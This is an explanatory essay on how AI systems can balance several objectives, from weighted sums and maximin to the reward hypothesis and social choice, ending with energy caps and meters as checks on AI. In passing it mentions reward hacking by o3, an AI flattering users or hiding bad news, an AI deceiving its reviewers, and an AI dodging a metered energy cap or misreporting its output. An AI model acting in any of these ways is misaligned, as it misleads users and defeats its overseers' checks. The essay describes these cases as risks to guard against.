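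Morozov's main objection, in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, is that people form their values partly by using new technology. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of daily life, yet talking with them is changing what people think about writing and teaching. A board that required AI to be fair and to save energy might produce something worthy that still felt "designed over our heads". Morozov would rather see cities, cooperatives and social movements build many different systems and discover what they are good for.

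Benanav agrees that experience changes what people value, as having a child does, but says someone still has to divide up the money. Some of Morozov's examples, such as AI systems run by a city for its schools and clinics, would need a lot of computing power and skilled staff. Benanav is more convincing on this point. Morozov is more convincing when he asks why people would want to spend so many evenings in meetings, and how a country could move to such a system.

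In *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) takes up the second of these questions and proposes a series of reforms rather than one abrupt change. No country has tried the two currencies, but some cities have let residents help decide on investment. In 1989 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began inviting residents to assemblies that set priorities for part of its investment budget, and many other cities copied it. Later studies of Brazilian cities linked the practice to more spending on health and sanitation and to lower infant mortality. However, Porto Alegre's residents were allocating only a small part of the city's spending, in ordinary money, and later city governments gradually weakened the process.

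## How can an AI pursue several objectives, and does that remove the problem?

The members of Benanav's investment boards would vote whenever one project was better in some ways and worse in others. An AI running a power grid might face thousands of such choices an hour, too many to vote on, so somebody has to give it a rule in advance, and computer scientists have developed several.

### Narrowing the options

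A cautious AI could first discard every option that, like plan C, is worse than some other option on at least one objective and better on none. The remaining options form the Pareto front, where improving one objective always means worsening another.

Narrowing the choice to the Pareto front, the plans that no other plan beats on every objective, becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. If 1,000 plans have random scores that are independent across objectives, an average of about 7 will be on the front with two objectives. With ten objectives, about 765 will be, because nearly every plan is better than any given rival on at least one objective. Real objectives often rise and fall together, which shrinks the front, but the AI will usually still have many plans to choose from.

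### Weighted sums

The most common way to choose is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a town has three plans for the winter, each scored for warmth and food. The first, (10, 0), keeps everyone warm but provides no food. The second, (4, 4), provides a modest amount of each. The third, (0, 10), provides plenty of food but no heating.

No weights select the second plan. If warmth has weight w and food has weight 1 − w, the first plan scores 10w and the third scores 10(1 − w). One of the weights must be at least a half, so either the first or the third plan scores at least 5. The second plan always scores 4, although it is the only one that leaves nobody without heat or food.

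The second plan is on the Pareto front, but on a chart of warmth against food it lies below the straight line joining the other two. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that such an option can't rank first under any weighted sum. A middle plan of (6, 6) would lie above the line and would rank first with any weight on warmth between 0.4 and 0.6.

The flaw matters less when the AI can alternate between plans. Using the first plan on odd days and the third on even days gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Alternating works well for charging two batteries, where the average is what matters, but poorly for heating homes in January, because they need heat every day.

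### Priorities, limits and targets

Another approach is to rank the objectives. An AI that puts warmth first and uses food only to break ties will choose (10, 0). Under this ranking, even the smallest gain in warmth outweighs any amount of food, so food rarely affects the choice. A threshold makes the ranking more sensible. If the AI must reach a warmth of at least 3 and then provide as much food as it can, it will choose (4, 4).

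A hard constraint works like a threshold that the AI must always meet, whatever it could gain elsewhere. Constraints can conflict, as some of the chiller engineers' limits did, so the AI needs to know which one to give up first, or when to stop and call somebody.

Maximin judges each plan by its lowest score and picks the plan for which this is highest. It selects (4, 4), because the other two plans each have a zero. But it would also prefer (4, 4) to (3.9, 100), giving up an enormous amount of food for a trace of warmth. Soft maximin is a compromise that pays most attention to the lowest score without ignoring the rest. One version adds up −e⁻ˣ for every score x:

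| Rule | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) | (3.9, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | 51.95 |
| Maximin | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Soft maximin | −1.00 | −0.04 | −1.00 | −0.02 |

With this version, the AI would let warmth fall from 4 to about 3.3 in return for abundant food, but no lower, however much food there was.

These rules still need a common scale. Under maximin, the town chooses (4, 4) over (3, 9). If it had scored warmth out of 20 instead of 10, the same two plans would be (8, 4) and (6, 9), and it would choose the second. Whoever sets the scales therefore influences the decision in much the same way as whoever sets the weights.

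An AI can also aim for a range instead of a maximum. Animals do this with salt, since both too little and too much can kill them. An AI told to keep homes between 18 and 22 degrees gains nothing by heating them to 40, so once the homes are warm, it has no reason to take fuel from everyone else. Somebody has to choose the ranges, and the model has to stick to them. GPT-4o mini often failed to stick to them in the *BioBlue* experiment.

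### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that learning to maximise a single number, the reward used in reinforcement learning, could account for all of intelligence. They imagined an AI that gets a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. They thought a single reward could also cover several aims, because developers could combine them in a weighted sum.

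Vamplew and colleagues replied that the pebble collector was alarmingly like the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything else to make them. They also objected that a weighted sum misses some of the best compromises, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities when the amounts vary continuously.

Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology is weaker. Animals have many drives, with no single one in charge, and they value food more when they are hungry. But a single reward can also depend on how hungry the animal is. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that evolution favoured one thing, reproduction, and produced creatures with many aims. This supports the idea that one measure can produce complex intelligence, but it also suggests that such an intelligence may pursue other aims, as people who use contraception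 do.

Their practical argument is better. An AI that has learned only a plan's total score, say 7, can't tell how much of it came from warmth and how much from food. If people later decide that food matters more, the AI has to learn again which plans are good. If it had kept separate scores for warmth and food, it could recalculate the total at once, and could also explain which loss it accepted for which gain.

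In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a single reward, added up over time, can represent a goal if and only if the preferences behind it meet five conditions. One of their examples is a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The taxi's owners must be able to compare any two outcomes, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. If they prefer one outcome to another, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both must not change that. For any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad must be exactly as attractive as the middling one. Finally, adding the same experience to the start of two possible futures may weaken the owners' preference between them but must not reverse it.

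An AI trying to balance warmth and food can break the last condition. After a warm day it should provide food, and after a day with plenty of food it should provide warmth. A reward that depends only on the latest day can't express this, but one that also depends on how much warmth and food people have already had can. The developers can therefore keep a single reward if they give the AI a better record of the past.

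A limit on average energy use breaks the condition about adding a third outcome. Suppose a factory may use no more than 100 units of energy on average:

| Plan | Output (tonnes) | Energy (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 100 |
| Fast | 8 | 120 |
| Slow | 1 | 60 |
| Coin toss between steady and slow | 3 | 80 |
| Coin toss between fast and slow | 4.5 | 90 |

The steady plan is better than the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. But both coin tosses stay within the limit on average, and the one that includes the fast plan is better because it produces more. A single fixed reward can't produce this reversal, so using a reward in place of a constraint may lead the AI to choose differently than its owners would.

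*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward can't represent options as incomparable, such as two careers that some philosophers think nobody can rank. It calls for openness to other ways of describing goals, not for abandoning rewards.

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote the original paper, have since moved some way towards their critics. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they concede that pursuing one signal doesn't seem to suit a general AI that users can steer. They list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results and energy consumption, and propose that a neural network should select and combine them to fit what the user wants. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. It would then keep adjusting the combination based on the user's feedback.

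This is much safer than rewarding an AI for energy alone. However, the AI would still maximise a single number at any given moment, and the proposal puts user satisfaction at the top. An AI could raise satisfaction by flattering users or hiding bad news, much as later versions of o3 learned to do whatever they believed the grader rewarded.

### Several values in one language model

Much recent work on language models keeps separate scores for aims such as helpfulness and safety. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes methods that look for models on the Pareto front, where no score can be improved without lowering another. One method, PAMA, turns this search into a simpler problem with an exact solution. This makes the front easier to reach but doesn't determine which point on it is best.

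Another technique, Chebyshev scalarisation, compares each option with an ideal and minimises the largest shortfall. If the ideal winter is (10, 10), the largest shortfall is 6 for the plan (4, 4) and 10 for both (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the technique selects (4, 4), the compromise that weighted sums miss. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* overstates the technique by crediting it with keeping safety above a mandatory threshold. If every available option is unsafe, an AI using it will still pick one. Enforcing a threshold requires a separate rule that allows the AI to refuse.

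Adding a second value to a model's training can also make the first harder to achieve. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) argues that earlier methods overlooked conflicts inside the model, where changing its parameters to improve one quality worsens another. A particular training method may therefore be unable to reach a compromise that seems possible in theory.

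Different people also want different compromises. Suppose half a town cares only about warmth and the other half only about food. The average of their weights would describe someone who cares equally about both, and nobody in the town does. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns a separate score for each value and sorts people into groups with similar priorities. This describes the disagreement more accurately, but a town with one heating system must still settle on a single compromise.

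MaxMin-RLHF applies maximin to groups of users, training a language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects this method to a classic theorem about steering several average scores into a target region at once. The theorem requires that any mixture of acceptable results is also acceptable, and that the AI always finds the best response. Neural networks don't reliably meet either requirement, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for the models people use. Sen's objection to always putting the worst-off first also applies here.

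### Values that preferences leave out

All these methods start from scores or choices. Suppose Nina uses her pottery kiln on Tuesday instead of visiting her sister. A preference list based on that choice would rank the kiln above the visit, but she may have been making her sister a birthday present. An AI that used the list to plan her future Tuesdays could put pottery ahead of her sister when her sister matters more to her.

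In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that an AI should satisfy preferences. They argue that preferences don't contain the reasons behind them, and that rational choice theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed to. On this view, an AI that operates a power grid should warn people before a planned cut and keep hospitals supplied, even if most customers would rather it kept their televisions on for a football match.

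In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this to institutions. An AI that perfectly follows a power company's instructions can still do harm if the company's aims conflict with everyone else's. They therefore want to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, using "thick models of value" that separate lasting values from passing wishes and help an AI apply a value in unfamiliar situations.

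This addresses a weakness in the scores, since no choice of weights could explain why Nina used the kiln. But understanding two values well doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict. A rich description is also harder to check than a number. If a grid's AI cuts power to a suburb and justifies the decision by its understanding of fairness, the residents may struggle to prove that it made a mistake.

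### The case for one number

The American economist Michael Jensen raised this objection about company managers in 2001. Suppose the owners tell a manager to raise profits, protect jobs and save energy, without saying how much each matters. He can justify closing a factory by pointing to the profits and the energy saved, or keeping it open by pointing to the jobs. Almost any decision serves at least one of these goals, so the owners can't hold him to account, and he can do what suits him.

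Jensen wanted managers to maximise the firm's long-run market value. He didn't think this covered everything that mattered and left problems such as pollution and monopoly to governments, so his single objective depends on limits that others set.

Jensen's argument is strong against a vague list of objectives, and applies equally to an AI whose developers can explain away any result. But it requires only a definite way to judge success, and gives no reason to prefer a physical quantity. A published formula with several measures meets that requirement, as does a single objective with firm limits. Owners could hold the chiller AI to account easily enough, because they could check both its electricity use and whether it had broken any of its 83 limits.

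In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that gives a deeper reason for combining everything into one number. Suppose each person's preferences among risky prospects are consistent, roughly in the sense of Bowling and colleagues' first four conditions, and so are society's. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of how good they are for each person.

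The winter numbers show why this is persuasive if they now measure how good each plan is for Nina and for Paul, on a scale where a half chance of 10 is as good as a certain 5. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is then worth 5 to each of them, so both would prefer it to a certain (4, 4). A planner who applied maximin to the final results would choose (4, 4) against both their preferences, because the coin toss always leaves one of them with 0.

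This doesn't contradict the earlier example, because the numbers there measured amounts of warmth and food, not how much good they did. If the benefit of each amount is its square root, (4, 4) is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and the other two plans are worth about 3.16 each, so a simple sum selects the compromise. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding up benefits to people, but not adding up kilowatt-hours.

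It also has a drawback, which the economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967. With equal weights, giving Nina 10 and Paul nothing scores the same as tossing a coin to decide who gets the 10. Most people think the coin toss is fairer, because it gives Paul a chance. Someone who agrees has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Diamond rejected the assumption that adding the same third outcome to two options can't change society's preference between them. People who accept every assumption still have to find the weights, because the theorem doesn't supply them.

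### Who sets the weights?

People could vote on the options instead, without giving any weights. Suppose three residents rank three sites for a dam:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | North | South | East |
| Paul | South | East | North |
| A farmer | East | North | South |

Two of the three prefer north to south, two prefer south to east, and two prefer east to north. The majority preferences form a cycle, so an AI told to follow the majority would have no best site to choose.

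Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can do all of the following: produce a consistent order whatever people's rankings are, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid letting one person decide every time. The same circle can appear if the three rankings come from cost, safety and landscape instead of three people. Comparing options criterion by criterion, as Munda does, therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty.

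If residents could also report how strongly they felt on a common scale, the AI could avoid this problem by adding up the strengths. But somebody would have to decide how Nina's mild dislike compared with the farmer's fury, which means choosing weights again.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes an alternative in which each group sets its own targets for an AI instead of merging them with other groups' targets. This suits personal assistants, since one person's can be blunt and another's polite, but it doesn't suit a decision like whether to build a dam, because all the groups have to live with the same result.

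Vamplew and colleagues note that the engineers who build a system are usually neither ethicists nor legal experts, and may not be responsible for how others use it. They want an AI to lay out the trade-offs so that other people can choose among them. This makes the choice visible, though not necessarily fair. A company that lets customers adjust the weights will have much influence through the default settings, because most customers will never change them.

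### The forest that nobody listed

Suppose now that everyone agrees on the weights. A country has 10 units of land, which it can use for energy, farms or forest. People value all three, but whoever wrote the AI's objective forgot the forest:

| What the AI tries to do | Energy | Farms | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise 0.6 × energy + 0.4 × farms | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise energy, with at least 3 units of farms | 7 | 3 | 0 |
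| Maximise energy × farms | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Maximise the smaller of the two | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Provide 3 units of each and stop | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Protecting farms does not protect the forest, and neither does a more balanced way of combining energy and farms, because the AI still gains by cutting down the last tree. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted items applies to any incomplete objective of this kind, however many items it includes.

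A longer list of objectives protects more things, and it may protect some that nobody listed, such as a forest that keeps the farms' water clean. But people can't list what they haven't noticed, and they often notice things like quiet or birdsong only after losing them.

### Limits, doubt and revision

In the last row of the table, the AI has a stopping point, so it leaves 4 units alone. If all three uses matter equally, this is close to the best division, even though the objective didn't include forests. The protection is partly luck, because a stopping point doesn't specify which land to use.

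A second reply is to make the AI unsure of its objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such an AI can have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose an AI could drain a pond for solar panels, and estimates an 80 percent chance that people would gain 10 from this and a 20 percent chance that they would lose 20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Asking first is worth 8 if people approve the project when it would benefit them and reject it when it wouldn't. Asking remains better as long as people answer wrongly less than a third of the time.

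An AI that is certain has no reason to ask, even if it is wrong. If it has never considered that people might swim in the pond, it can't be unsure about that in a way that would lead it to ask. Uncertainty therefore works best for questions somebody has already thought of, such as how much farmland matters compared with energy.

Vamplew and colleagues give an example of what an AI might do when it is unsure. A parrot escapes in an automated factory, and the factory's AI recognises it as an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against production. The AI should ask a responsible person, or shut down safely if it can't reach one. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the AI has to act at once and report its decision for review.

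The review is part of a larger cycle in which the AI works out good plans for many possible weights, people or the AI choose a plan, and reviewers look at the results. If the weights were wrong, the AI can switch to another plan without learning everything again. If an objective was missing, the developers have to add it and train the AI further. This cycle is the best answer to the problem of omissions, because nobody has to get the list of objectives right the first time.

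This works only if somebody notices the loss in time and has the power to act. Reviewers could save half a forest, but they couldn't bring back an extinct bird species. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a much more intelligent AI might deceive its reviewers or be too complex for them to understand.

### Energy as a limit and a check

A physical quantity is more useful for limiting an AI than for giving it a purpose. Suppose a region limits the AI that runs its factories to 100 gigawatt-hours a month. A circuit breaker can enforce this limit however the AI interprets its instructions, whereas a rule such as "be fair" depends on the AI's interpretation. The limit also restricts how much damage a mistaken objective can do before anyone notices. But it has to cover electricity from any power stations and solar panels that the AI builds for itself, or the AI will have a reason to generate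 unmetered power.

A limit on the total doesn't protect any particular person. If the AI also supplied homes, it could stay within its allowance by cutting off Paul's oxygen machine, so keeping the machine running would require a separate rule. The planners should also watch the limit's shadow price. If another kilowatt-hour would bring benefits worth €2 and cost only €0.30, including the harm from pollution, the limit is probably too low.

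A similar argument has begun about limiting AI by one measure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on capability limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. It preferred to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December that perplexity is easy to game, misses what models learn through reinforcement learning and would push companies to do more of it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the gaming with a very capable model that would score infinitely badly because it never produces the letter Z. They still think the cap would be worth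 having as part of a wider set of limits.

Energy figures can also expose false reports. Making 1,000 tonnes of ammonia takes at least 17.5 terajoules (trillion joules), based on the chemical minimum. If an AI reports making that much with 15 terajoules, either it has overstated its output or some of the energy bypassed the meter. Inspectors can tell that something is wrong without understanding how the AI runs the plant.

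This check works only if the AI can't alter the meter and gets no reward for a good reading. Even then, it can only show that something has changed. A sudden rise in a region's electricity use might come from a hidden factory, a broken pump or a heatwave, and somebody would have to go and find out which.
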